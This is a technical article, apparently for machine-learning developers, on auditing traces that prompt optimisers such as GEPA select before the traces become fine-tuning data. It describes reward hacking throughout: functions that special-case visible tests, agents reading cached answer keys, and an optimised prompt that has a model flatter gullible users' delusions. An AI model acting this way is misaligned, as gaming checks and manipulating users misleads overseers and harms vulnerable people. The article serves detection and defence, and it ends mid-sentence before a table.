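# Auditing optimiser-selected traces before they become fine-tuning data

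## From prompt search to fine-tuning data

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers have two main ways of fitting one to a task. They can change the prompt, the instructions and worked examples that go before each input, or they can change the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that determine what it writes. Anyone can read a prompt and delete a bad line, which nobody can do with weights.

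Software can now both optimise prompts and fine-tune models. A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for instructions or examples that raise a score, without changing the model's weights. The score comes from a metric, a function that takes the model's output, usually along with a correct answer or another reference, and returns a number. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. The developer collects pairs of inputs and good outputs, and training adjusts the model until it tends to produce similar outputs.

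Some developers use an optimiser to find a good prompt, run the model with that prompt on many tasks, and fine-tune on the runs that score well. They usually save each of these runs as a trace, the full record of one run on one task: the inputs, the model's reasoning, any calls to outside tools, and the final output. Fine-tuning on traces therefore teaches a model how to go about a task as well as what to answer.

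The weak point is the metric, which only approximates what the developer wants. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the metric's purpose. If hacked traces score well enough to enter the training data, fine-tuning teaches the model to hack. An audit between the search and the training could prevent this.

For example, a program might write Python functions from short descriptions. Each task comes with a few visible unit tests, each of which calls the function on a known input and compares the result with a known answer. The metric returns 1 if the function passes all of them and 0 otherwise. A correct function scores 1, but so does a function that just checks for the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

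### How GEPA finds a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimiser that learns from written feedback as well as scores. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the optimisation problem broadly enough to cover fine-tuning too. A task is a pair (x, m), where x is the input and m is whatever the evaluator needs, such as a set of unit tests. A program with prompts Π and weights Θ turns x into an output y. The metric μ(y, m) scores that output between 0 and 1, and it is the only part of the formula that reflects what the developer really wants. The aim is to choose Π and Θ to maximise the average score. GEPA searches over Π while holding Θ fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes Θ.

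The search runs as a loop:

1. GEPA splits the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. It picks a prompt to revise. Candidates are the prompts with the top score on at least one selection task, minus any that another prompt dominates. The more tasks a prompt leads on, the likelier GEPA is to pick it.
3. It runs the program with that prompt on a small batch from the feedback set, and records the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors.
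4. A second language model, the reflection model, receives the prompt together with this record and writes a revised prompt.
5. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score has not improved, GEPA discards the revision. Otherwise the revision joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

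Step 2 keeps the search from getting stuck by retaining prompts that are mediocre overall but solve one hard task, so later revisions can build on them. GEPA can also merge two successful candidates into one.

The resulting prompts are long but readable. In one of the paper's examples, a program answers questions that need facts from more than one document, and the prompt controls its second search. The starting prompt was one line naming the input and output fields. GEPA's replacement fills most of a page and includes advice, under headings, on working out which document is still missing, as well as a worked example about the population of Madeira. Across six tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates weights, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer runs. It beat MIPROv2, the previous leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%.

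GEPA ships with DSPy, an open-source Python framework for building programs out of language model calls. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* describes some defaults that matter to an auditor. The batch in step 3 holds three tasks, and any task with a perfect score is dropped before reflection because working behaviour needs no repair. A function that gets a perfect score by cheating is dropped too, so it never reaches the reflection model. Even the lightest preset calls the metric about 1,330 times for a program with two prompts and 100 tasks, and each call is another chance for the search to favour a prompt that happens to suit the metric's quirks.

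### One metric in three places

BetterTogether is the DSPy component that chains prompt optimisation and fine-tuning. In DSPy's documentation example, `p` is the prompt optimiser GEPA, `w` is the fine-tuning component BootstrapFinetune, and the strategy string "p -> w" sets their order. The example passes `metric=metric` to both components and to BetterTogether itself, so the same function guides the prompt search, determines which traces become training data, and ranks the original, prompt-optimised and fine-tuned programs at the end.

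BetterTogether does this final ranking on held-out tasks, by default a tenth of the training set. Holding tasks out guards against a program that has memorised its training tasks, but not against one that has learned to game the metric, because the same trick scores just as well on new tasks.

The code doesn't require this arrangement. GEPA and BootstrapFinetune each take their own metric, so a developer could give BootstrapFinetune a stricter one than GEPA's. The documented example doesn't do this, and people tend to copy examples.

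After GEPA selects a prompt for the code-writing program, BootstrapFinetune runs the program with that prompt on 10,000 training tasks and records one trace for each. The program generates its own training data this way unless the developer supplies a stronger "teacher" program to produce the traces. BootstrapFinetune then scores the traces, drops the failures, turns the rest into training pairs and starts the fine-tuning job. When the job ends, it swaps the new model into the program. In DSPy's published source code, BootstrapFinetune does all this in a single call to the `compile` function, without stopping between collecting the traces and training on them.

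### Which scores let a trace through

BootstrapFinetune takes a metric but no threshold. According to DSPy's *Optimizers* guide, it gathers successful traces in the same way as BootstrapFewShot, a related component that puts traces into prompts as worked examples. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* gives two rules for that component. If the developer sets a threshold, a trace passes when its score reaches it. Otherwise, a trace passes when Python treats its score as true, which it does for every number except zero. Since BootstrapFinetune has no threshold, only the second rule applies.

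| What the metric returns | What happens to the trace |
| --- | --- |
| True, or 1.0 | Becomes training data |
| 0.1 (say, one test passed out of ten) | Becomes training data |
| False, or 0 | Dropped |
| Nothing, because the developer supplied no metric | Becomes training data |

The problem in the second row is easy to miss because GEPA works well with fractional scores, which let it rank two bad prompts. If the code-writing program's metric returned the share of tests passed, GEPA would search sensibly, but BootstrapFinetune would then train even on functions that fail nine tests in ten. A single line fixes this by making the metric return pass or fail at the fine-tuning stage.

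Fractional metrics are common. DSPy's *Tutorial* on privacy-conscious delegation uses GEPA to improve a program that consults an outside model without revealing a user's private details. Its metric averages answer quality with the share of private details withheld, so a good answer that leaks them all still scores 0.5. This is harmless in prompt optimisation, the tutorial's subject, but a developer who reused the metric with BootstrapFinetune would be training on traces that leak private details.

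DSPy's built-in judges, which use a language model to grade answers, have a safeguard against this. According to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*, they return a pass or fail (with a default threshold of 0.66) when the optimiser gives them the trace, and the raw fraction when it doesn't. But in a proposed fix from late 2025, the developer CDBiddulph reported that the function that collects traces always gave metrics an empty trace. BootstrapFinetune calls that same function. In any version with this fault, an answer the judge scored at 0.05 would go into the training data.

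The preferred kind of GEPA metric returns an object holding both a score and written feedback. By default, Python treats an object as true whatever it contains, so a filter that reuses such a metric may keep a trace that scored zero. A developer should confirm on a known failure that a score of zero causes the trace to be dropped.

DSPy's *Tutorial* on classification compares fine-tuning with and without a metric. A Llama model with a billion parameters learns to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories by imitating traces from GPT-4o-mini, a larger model. When the traces came from 500 unlabelled questions and were all used for training, without a metric, the small model got 51 of 99 test questions right. With labels and a metric that kept only traces with the correct category, it got 85 of 98. The larger model got 55 of 100. One run on about a hundred questions is thin evidence,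 but the difference is big and illustrates why developers filter. The metric checked only the category, however, so the reasoning went into the training data unchecked.

Randomness in the metric also causes errors. If a metric scores the same trace differently on different runs, as a model judge or a flaky unit test will, the filter keeps some traces that passed only by chance. DSPy's developers advise making metrics deterministic wherever possible.

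### What the combination gains

The idea of joining the two steps dates from 2024, when *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) alternated between optimising a program's prompts and fine-tuning its weights, with the model acting as its own teacher. The paper tested this on three open models (mistral-7b, llama-2-7b and llama-3-8b) in multi-step question answering, mathematical reasoning and classification. On average across models and tasks, the combination beat fine-tuning alone by up to 60% and prompt optimisation alone by up to 6%. This difference suggests that the prompt supplied most of the improvement. If so, much of what fine-tuning teaches a model is behaviour, good or bad, that the prompt had already drawn out.

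DSPy reports a later study by the data company Databricks, which used GEPA and GPT-4.1 to extract information from long business documents. Fine-tuning alone added 1.9 points over the baseline, GEPA alone added 2.1, and the two together added 4.8.

All of these gains are on a task metric, which can't distinguish a program that is better at the task from one that only scores better. This hardly matters when the metric compares an answer with a known correct one, but it could matter a great deal when the metric is a handful of unit tests.

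Current advice is to start with prompts and fine-tune late, if at all. DSPy's *Optimizers* guide recommends that most teams fine-tune only once prompt optimisation has stopped helping, and says the extra gain is usually small and sometimes negative. Databricks found that prompt optimisation matched or outperformed fine-tuning. The GEPA project recommends a quick prompt search first, then fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for additional gains. GEPA is still the usual point of comparison, and *ContraPrompt* (2026), which proposes a rival method, treats it as the state of the art among optimisers that revise prompts by reflecting on traces.

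Prompt search can also supply training data in other forms. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes Forge, a system that synthesises new training examples while it optimises prompts. To test whether those examples were useful for training weights, the researchers trained two copies of one Qwen3.5 model for 100 steps each with GRPO. One copy had only the original training data, and the other also had the Forge examples that an automatic verifier had admitted. This is reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning, and the prompt search supplies new examples rather than a filtered set of old runs. But an automatic check still decides which of these examples the model trains on, and any flaws it misses go into training.

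### Why the audit belongs between the stages

Before fine-tuning, the prompt is readable English, so if GEPA has added a line that encourages special-casing the tests, a person can find the line, delete it and run the program again. Once the model has been trained on the resulting traces, it may keep special-casing the tests even if the line is deleted.

The rejected traces are also still available at this point, so an auditor can compare them with the ones the metric accepted. It is easier to delete a bad trace before training than to remove its effect afterwards, which at best requires training again from the earlier model.

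In DSPy, `compile` goes straight from collecting traces to training, so this gap exists only if the developer creates it. The records are also easy to lose. MLflow, a logging tool that works with DSPy, doesn't save traces from optimisation runs unless the developer enables this, and GEPA attaches its history of candidate prompts to the finished program only if the developer sets `track_stats=True`.

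The developer can run GEPA by itself with its history switched on and save the winning program. The developer then runs that program over the training tasks with DSPy's evaluation tool and keeps every trace with its score, including failures. MLflow saves traces from these evaluation runs by default. After the audit, the surviving traces should go directly to the model's fine-tuning interface. Calling BootstrapFinetune instead would run the program over the tasks again and could produce new, unaudited traces.

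### Measuring an audit

Suppose that 6,000 of the code-writing program's 10,000 traces pass the visible tests and are accepted, while the other 4,000 fail and are rejected. Suppose also that 600 of the accepted functions are bad. (These figures are invented, and real proportions vary widely.) An audit has to find these 600 false passes, which are traces that the metric accepts although they are wrong or gamed. Some are hacks, such as a function that returns stored answers for the test inputs. Others are honest mistakes, such as a sorting function that crashes on an empty list when no visible test tries one. Both kinds do damage as training data, but a check that finds one may be useless against the other.

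Now suppose that a check of the 6,000 accepted traces flags 450 false passes and 270 sound traces, 720 in total. Its catch rate, the share of bad traces that it flags, is 450 out of 600, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound traces that it flags, is 270 out of 5,400, or 5%. Even at that rate, more than a third of the flagged traces are sound, because sound traces outnumber bad ones nine to one. If the developer deletes everything flagged, 5,280 traces remain and 150 of them are bad.

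A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a check that flagged every trace would catch 100% of the bad ones. Measuring either rate requires knowing which traces are bad. For the code-writing program, auditors could find out by running each function against a much larger set of hidden tests, or by having programmers read a sample.

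## How a flawed metric concentrates bad traces in the accepted set

In the last example, 600 of the 6,000 accepted functions were bad. That share depends on how often the program succeeds and how often a failure passes the metric. Even if the metric rarely passes a bad trace, bad traces can make up most of the training set if the tasks are hard enough.

### The false-pass formula

Let α be the true success rate, the share of all traces that are sound, and let ε be the chance that a bad trace passes the metric. Suppose for now that every sound trace passes too. The pass rate, which is the score the developer sees, is then

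α + (1 − α)ε

and the share of accepted traces that are bad is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive this expression from Bayes' theorem for maths answers, but it holds for any pass-or-fail metric.

Suppose the code-writing program starts with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, so half its functions are correct and one in 20 bad functions passes the visible tests. Of 10,000 traces, 5,000 are sound and pass, and 250 of the 5,000 bad ones also pass. Bad traces therefore make up 4.8% of the 5,250 accepted.

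Now suppose GEPA finds a prompt that encourages special-casing the tests, which raises ε to 0.30 and leaves α unchanged. Then 1,500 bad traces pass, so the accepted set grows to 6,500 and 23% of it is bad. The score rises from 52.5% to 65%, although the program writes no more correct functions than before.

A real improvement could also have produced the 65% pass rate, so the developer can't tell the two cases apart from the pass rate alone. With ε still at 0.05, α would have to be about 0.63, and only 2.8% of the accepted traces would be bad.

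### Hard tasks

If α and ε are both 0.05, 500 of the 10,000 traces are sound and 475 bad ones pass, so about 49% of the accepted set is bad. The metric is as strict as it was at the start of the previous example, but there are far fewer sound traces, so bad ones make up more of what it accepts.

An average success rate doesn't show this, because most task sets mix easy and hard problems. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, had a 7-billion-parameter maths model attempt a large problem set repeatedly. It solved about 40% of the problems on almost every attempt and about 18% on almost none. Any passing traces from that 18% deserve much more suspicion than the overall pass rate suggests.

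Hand-checked maths solutions show the same pattern. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions with correct final answers for faulty reasoning. For one 72-billion-parameter maths model, the share of false passes rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. Stronger models do better on a given problem but still produce false passes. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions on which a baseline model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by valid reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 correct answers were false passes, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected for being prone to false passes, these rates are closer to a worst case than to an average.

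*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured ε, the false-positive rate, on 257 programming problems before and after adding tests. The mean fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. The median was only 0.60% before the additions, so a minority of problems with weak tests accounted for most of the false positives. The extra tests also rejected more correct solutions, whose pass rate fell from 99.99% to 89.98%.

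The stricter tests reject some sound traces, so the assumption that every sound trace passes no longer holds, and α in the denominator becomes cα, where c is the share of sound traces that pass. If half of all traces are sound, the stricter tests cut the bad share of the accepted set from about 7.6% to 2.3%. If only one in 20 is sound, as can happen on hard tasks, they cut it from 61% but still leave it at 31%.

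### Trying again until something passes

BootstrapFinetune records one trace per task, so the data omits any task the program fails. Many developers want data from those tasks too and let the model try again. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model attempts each problem several times and the developer trains on the attempts with correct final answers. Deng and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem and excluded only the problems that yielded no correct answer.

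Retrying changes the mix of tasks in the accepted set, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found with short Python tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a false pass is more likely. For a single task, a pass on the tenth attempt is as trustworthy as a pass on the first if the attempts are independent.

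For Llama 3.1 8B, they class 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The standard tests pass a quarter of bad solutions. From these figures, the formula gives 3.6% of passes on easy tasks as bad, against 63% on hard ones. One attempt at each of 10,000 tasks would yield about 6,690 accepted traces, 16% of them bad. Retrying every task until something passes would yield 10,000, 28% of them bad. More than half of the 3,300 traces gained by retrying would be bad.

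Stroebl and colleagues also found that if one false pass does as much harm as four correct solutions do good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models they tested, even when the cost of computation is ignored. Nobody knows the right ratio for fine-tuning data, but the result is a reason not to assume that extra attempts only add useful data.

### What Rao and colleagues proved and measured

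Rao and colleagues state this as a proposition about "marginal" samples, meaning tasks that first produce a passing answer on attempt N. A task that needed more attempts probably has a lower true success rate, so its pass is more likely to be false. They prove that the expected share of false passes rises strictly with N.

The proof assumes that the metric accepts every correct answer, that ε is the same for all tasks, and that every value of α is equally likely before the first attempt. It also assumes exactly one pass in N attempts. Under those assumptions the expected share works out to

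Nε / (1 + Nε).

With ε = 0.05, that is 9% at two attempts, 17% at four, 29% at eight and 44% at 16.

The most doubtful assumption is that ε is constant. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because a multiple-choice answer is easier to guess than an open-ended one. ε also varies a lot between coding tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that on 70 of 150 tasks in one benchmark, more than a tenth of the solutions that passed the standard tests were wrong. If the hard tasks in a set have the best tests, the false-pass share could rise more slowly than the proposition predicts, or even fall.

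To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each maths problem up to eight times and kept the answers that matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. Three mathematicians with PhDs then re-marked 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from, and two language models re-marked 1,000 from each.

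| Attempts needed | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 28% false passes | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

All three columns rise, and the last figure in each is roughly double the first. If ε is 0.15, the formula gives figures of about the right size (23%, 38% and 55% at two, four and eight attempts). With 100 answers per group, the human figures are uncertain by nine or ten points either way, so the rise from 28% to 35% could be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is very unlikely to be.

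The levels are harder to interpret than the trend. Only one person read each answer, so we don't know how often the experts would have disagreed, and a strict reader may fail a solution for skipping a step that another would allow. Still, the gap more likely arose because the model judges missed errors. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at spotting faulty reasoning behind correct answers. A developer relying only on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct would estimate the damage at about a quarter of what the experts found.

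A second experiment shows the same selection with planted errors. Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20% of the problems and counted how often sampling produced an answer that matched a corrupted reference. The rate rose from 4.3% with two attempts per problem to 28.1% with 16.

The training results don't support making as few attempts as possible. After four rounds of training with the corrupted references, the model trained on two attempts per problem had fallen to 12.7% accuracy, while the one trained on 16 was at 19.1%. Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortage of usable data at two attempts. With clean references, 16 attempts did slightly worse than two on Llama-3.1-8B and slightly better on two Qwen models. Their own method makes two attempts and repairs the failures, with a check on the repaired reasoning. These experiments used preference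 training, which learns from pairs of good and bad answers, rather than supervised fine-tuning on good answers alone. They are good evidence about which traces get through, but much weaker evidence about how much harm those traces do.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

Prompt search adds an earlier round of selection. The prompt that GEPA returns may have the highest average score on the selection set because it is better, because it happened to do well on those particular tasks, or because it exploits a flaw in the metric.

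Luck alone can make a prompt look much better than it is. If 16 equally good prompts each have a true pass rate of 50% and are each scored on 16 tasks, the standard error of each score is 12.5 points. The best of 16 independent normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 22 points better than it is. With 256 tasks, the gap is under six points. In a real search, the prompts are scored on the same tasks, so their errors partly coincide and the winner's apparent lead is smaller.

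Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this overstatement in GEPA by scoring its prompts on 600 tasks that the search never used. With 16 selection tasks, GEPA's reported gain at classifying questions was 38.8 points, and the real gain was 19.2. At sorting bank customers' queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On grade-school maths, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the program had become 0.9 points worse. With 256 selection tasks, the reported and real gains differed by three points at most, although the search had found only three candidates at that budget. In longer runs, the overstatement on question classification was still 26.5 points with 16 tasks, but it had vanished with 256.

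Gains from gaming the metric carry over to new tasks, but this kind of luck doesn't. When the developer runs the winning prompt on 10,000 fresh tasks, the standard error is about half a point, so a 12.5-point rise there can't be chance. Hu and Tang compared answers with known labels, so their results measure the luck, not how often GEPA finds a flaw to exploit.

Some flaws in a metric can't be exploited. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a metric which adds the same amount to every score still ranks them correctly. If ε were the same under every prompt, the prompt with the highest α would likewise still win. But when ε differs between prompts, the search can pick a worse one. For example, a prompt with α = 0.55 and ε = 0.05 scores 57%, and loses to one with α = 0.50 and ε = 0.30, which scores 65%. Raising ε increases the score most on hard tasks,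 where there are more failures to turn into passes. An increase of 0.1 adds 5 points when α is 0.5 but 9.5 points when α is 0.05.

Searches have reportedly done this in production. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote the instructions for a model judge of code quality to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One revision replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the human ratings averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the placeholder prompt.

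In another of Wahi's cases, agents read cached answer keys and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. The formula's ε was then 1, and at least 32% of the accepted traces would have been false passes. The share would be higher if the agents also copied answers to tasks they could have solved. These reports come from one engineer, using test suites of 9 to 100 cases and no control runs, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

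### What an audit should record

The pass rate depends on both α and ε, so an auditor needs other information to separate them. Three records are easy to keep if the developer plans for them before collecting the traces.

Each accepted trace should be stored with the number of attempts made at its task and how many of them passed. Otherwise, a trace from a task that passed once in 16 attempts looks the same in the training file as one from a task that passed every time. Human readers can also sort the traces by number of attempts to decide which to read first, whatever the sample size.

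However, attempt counts won't reveal a trick that works every time. If the optimised prompt instructs the program to special-case the tests, hard tasks will pass on the first attempt and look easy. The auditor therefore also needs scores for the starting and final prompts on the same tasks. Hu and Tang recommend using 64 tasks that the search never used. In their experiments, this removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about six points, and confirming a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred tasks. Even a precise comparison on the same metric can rule out only luck. Determining whether the gain comes from α or ε requires a different check, such as hidden tests.

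The last is task difficulty, which the auditor should estimate from pass rates under the starting prompt, since the final prompt may have made gamed tasks look easy. These pass rates also include false passes, so if ε is about 0.05, the program may never actually solve a task that it passes 5% of the time. The traces most worth reading come from tasks that nearly always failed before the search and nearly always pass after it, because some of these will be large real improvements and others may be gamed.

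## Reading the optimised prompt before its traces

An auditor who wants to know whether a higher score is real or gamed can start with the prompt, because there is only one to read. Even a prompt of 10,000 characters takes less than ten minutes to read. Reading the code-writing program's 6,000 accepted functions at a minute each would take 100 hours.

A model can do a first reading with relatively few tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In one of Wahi's production runs, diagnosing the prompt's failures, drafting an edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the 100 test cases took about 45 million. Wahi has full token counts for only that run, but the gap of 3,000 to one is so large that the exact ratio hardly matters.

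### Why the hack is usually in the text

GEPA doesn't change the model's weights, so anything it learns from the scores can affect the program only through the prompt. If special-casing the tests raises the score and the program's model doesn't already do it, the obvious way for the search to get this behaviour is to add an instruction to do it. Reinforcement learning can train the same behaviour into the weights without a written instruction.

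In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this idea in three environments, each with a deliberately exploitable reward.

In hinted multiple choice, half the exam questions have a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint where there is one and answering correctly otherwise.

In targeted sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others check it. The reward favours agreeing only with the trusting users, so a model can increase its reward by identifying gullible users and encouraging their delusions.

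In word chain, the model links words through common phrases (ROCK to ROLL to DICE, by way of "rock and roll" and "roll the dice") and then criticises its own chain. A model grader reads the criticism and may reject a link because of it, so the model scores better by insisting that its work is correct.

Biddulph and Carroll optimised prompts with GEPA, trained models with reinforcement learning, and compared the two across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the GEPA prompts described the hack and whether the trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning. Prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack in a significant majority of cases. Trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently, and this held in all three environments.

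The choice of environments favours reading prompts over reading traces, because Biddulph and Carroll picked hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning about them first. They note that hacking in code usually takes planning, which tends to show in the reasoning, so the prompt's advantage could be smaller for the code-writing program. Reading the prompt also reveals hacking in a significant majority of cases but not all, so some prompts that cause hacking will look clean.

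### The sycophancy prompt

One of the optimised prompts from targeted sycophancy opens with an instruction to write authoritative commentary whose position depends entirely on how trusting the user has been. The prompt then gives a three-step procedure.

The model first scans the notes and sorts the user as a sceptic or a believer. People who consult doctors or lawyers, or who cross-check advice, count as sceptics, and the model is to treat their suspicions as delusions or stress reactions. People who act on advice without review count as believers, and the model is to tell them that their suspicions are true. Each group has its own keywords, such as "coincidence" for sceptics and "quantum" for believers.

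The second step sets the style, with no headers, plenty of bold type and a serious tone with technical jargon. The third sets out the reply from greeting to closing line. The reply should suggest therapy to sceptics and encryption or shielding to believers. In the sample replies, a sceptic who thinks the tiles are tracking them is told that there is no scientific evidence for it, while a believer is told that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and that they are not paranoid.

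The hack is clear once found, but much of the prompt is about formatting. Biddulph and Carroll therefore developed a method that automatically removes the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. Here it leaves little more than the sorting rule and the two sets of guidelines for replies.

They call the next step prompt sanitisation, which means deleting the instructions that describe the hack and keeping the rest. For the shortened sycophancy prompt, this leaves two lines. One calls for replying that there is no scientific evidence and citing psychology or stress, and the other for giving professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. Nothing remains that would make the model treat trusting users differently. (This double treatment is an illustration. In the experiments, Biddulph and Carroll shortened and sanitised prompts separately.)

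In the experiments, a language model did the deleting. The exploitable reward generally fell, the true reward rose, and the model using the cleaned prompt hacked less often. A developer should therefore expect a cleaned prompt to score worse on the selection metric, and shouldn't reject it for that reason.

The prompt can also show what to fix in the metric. Optimised sycophancy prompts often included instructions to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matched a reward criterion for suggesting that users talk to a human. In word chain, a prompt that recommends confident self-assessment is a sign that the grader shouldn't see the self-assessment. If the developer cleans the prompt but leaves the metric unchanged, the next search may find the same hack.

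### Hacks that a reader can miss

If a model already hacks under the starting prompt, the search puts no pressure on GEPA to write the hack into the optimised prompt. This happened in an early version of word chain, which asked for criticism "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote none even under the starting prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had to demand as many objections as possible to each link before they could measure what the search added. By default, DSPy also drops perfectly scored tasks before reflection, which makes this blind spot worse.

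Wording left in a prompt after sanitisation can also sustain a hack. In some hinted questions, the hint was a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. After sanitisation had removed the main description of the hack, one prompt still began "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the script's answer more often. In targeted sycophancy, a leftover instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. In such cases the model still hacked, though less than before sanitisation.

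Other changes look harmless unless the reader compares them with the original prompt. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) optimised 148 prompts, each of which asked for a piece of writing that met checkable constraints. TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts using written critiques, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which still passes the check. It also banned words that the original had allowed.

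A model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for changes of this kind, and 37% of those from PrefPO, Singhal and colleagues' own optimiser. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, and no human checked its verdicts, so the difference between the optimisers is more informative than either rate. The comparison didn't include GEPA. When the researchers told PrefPO to change as little as possible, the rate fell to 31%. Those prompts would also be much easier to compare with the originals line by line, because they were about twice as long as the originals, while TextGrad's were nearly 15 times as long. However, fewer of them passed on all 20 runs (75.7%, against 84.5% for TextGrad).

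A hack can also look like a house-style rule. Wahi describes an optimiser that made a program begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of terms that the model judge favoured. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the program was no more precise at finding defects. In another case, a wrong label led the optimiser to delete correct tax-compliance rules, and reading the final prompt alone would not reveal the deletion.

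Prompt search may also miss hacks that reinforcement learning would find. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, although showing GEPA some traces from a trained model closed part of the gap. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found a similar gap. They simulated real regulations without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. With the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, while three methods that left the weights fixed rediscovered 43% to 54%.

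A hack that the search never found can't have spread through the optimised prompt to the traces it produces, so it matters little for them. It matters more if the developer later uses the same metric for reinforcement learning. A clean prompt is weak evidence that the metric is safe to train against.

### Worked examples

Some optimisers choose worked examples as well as instructions. BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2 take these examples from the program's own successful runs, so a false pass can end up in the prompt as a worked example. Suppose the code-writing program's prompt has one harmless instruction and four worked examples, two of which check for the visible test inputs and return stored answers. The program may well do the same, although no instruction mentions special-casing. Biddulph and Carroll list examples of hacking among the ways a prompt can cause a hack without explaining it.

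If 4.8% of accepted traces are bad, as under the starting prompt in the earlier example, the chance that four traces picked at random include at least one bad one is 18%. If 23% are bad, the chance is 65%. An optimiser may pick bad traces more often than that, because it favours the examples that raise the score most, and gamed ones may do that very well.

The prompt contains so few examples that an auditor can check each one far more thoroughly than the traces in a large set. For the code-writing program, the auditor can run each example against hidden tests and read its reasoning in full. Passing the visible tests is no further evidence that an example is sound, because it had to pass them to get into the prompt. If an example shows a doubtful habit, the auditor can remove it and run the program on a few hundred tasks to see whether the habit goes away.

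Wahi has stricter rules for examples that an optimiser writes itself. Placeholders must replace names, dates and identifiers. The example must reconstruct a general pattern instead of quoting a test case, and it must set out a scenario, the relevant principle, a wrong response and a right one. If nobody can state the principle, the example probably teaches only a single case. The reviewer also looks for runs of about ten words copied from a training case. That check would flag every example taken from a real run, so it suits instructions and invented examples better. Wahi doesn't measure how much these rules catch, and they are aimed at memorisation, so an example can be original and well explained and still teach a hack.

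If an optimiser turns examples into instructions, a habit hidden in the examples might become readable. On one task, Singhal and colleagues started PrefPO from prompts that contained worked examples. The optimised prompt often contained none, which suggests that the optimiser had rewritten their content as instructions. They didn't try this with gamed examples.

### From reading to retesting

Reading can't settle how a prompt will behave. Over about 50 rounds of editing in Wahi's system, a model reviewer approved six edits that then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi points out elsewhere that one added line can change a model's behaviour a great deal while a long addition does almost nothing. The auditor therefore needs to test the program again after editing the prompt:

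1. Before the search, score the starting prompt on the selection metric and on an independent metric, meaning one that plays no part in choosing the prompt or the traces. Read some of the traces for hacks that the model already commits.
2. After the search, compare the final prompt with the starting one line by line. Mark additions, deletions, changed numbers and worked examples. If GEPA saved its history, find the revision that introduced each suspect line and see how far the score jumped.
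3. Ask of each change whether it would still be right if someone replaced every task in the training set. This is Wahi's test for memorised rules. A limit on contract length passes if it comes from a professional standard, but not if the optimiser inferred it from three failing cases. The wording may be identical, so this step can need someone who knows the field.
4. Delete the suspect instructions and examples, along with any jargon, role descriptions or sample phrases that go with them.
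5. Run the program again with the cleaned prompt and set the old traces aside. They still contain the hack, whatever happens to the prompt.
6. Score the starting, optimised and cleaned prompts on the same fresh tasks with both metrics.

Suppose the search for the code-writing program found one useful instruction, which raised the true success rate from 50% to 55%, and one hack, which raised the chance that a bad function passes from 5% to 30%. If cleaning removes only the hack, and the hidden tests catch every bad function, the scores would be as follows.

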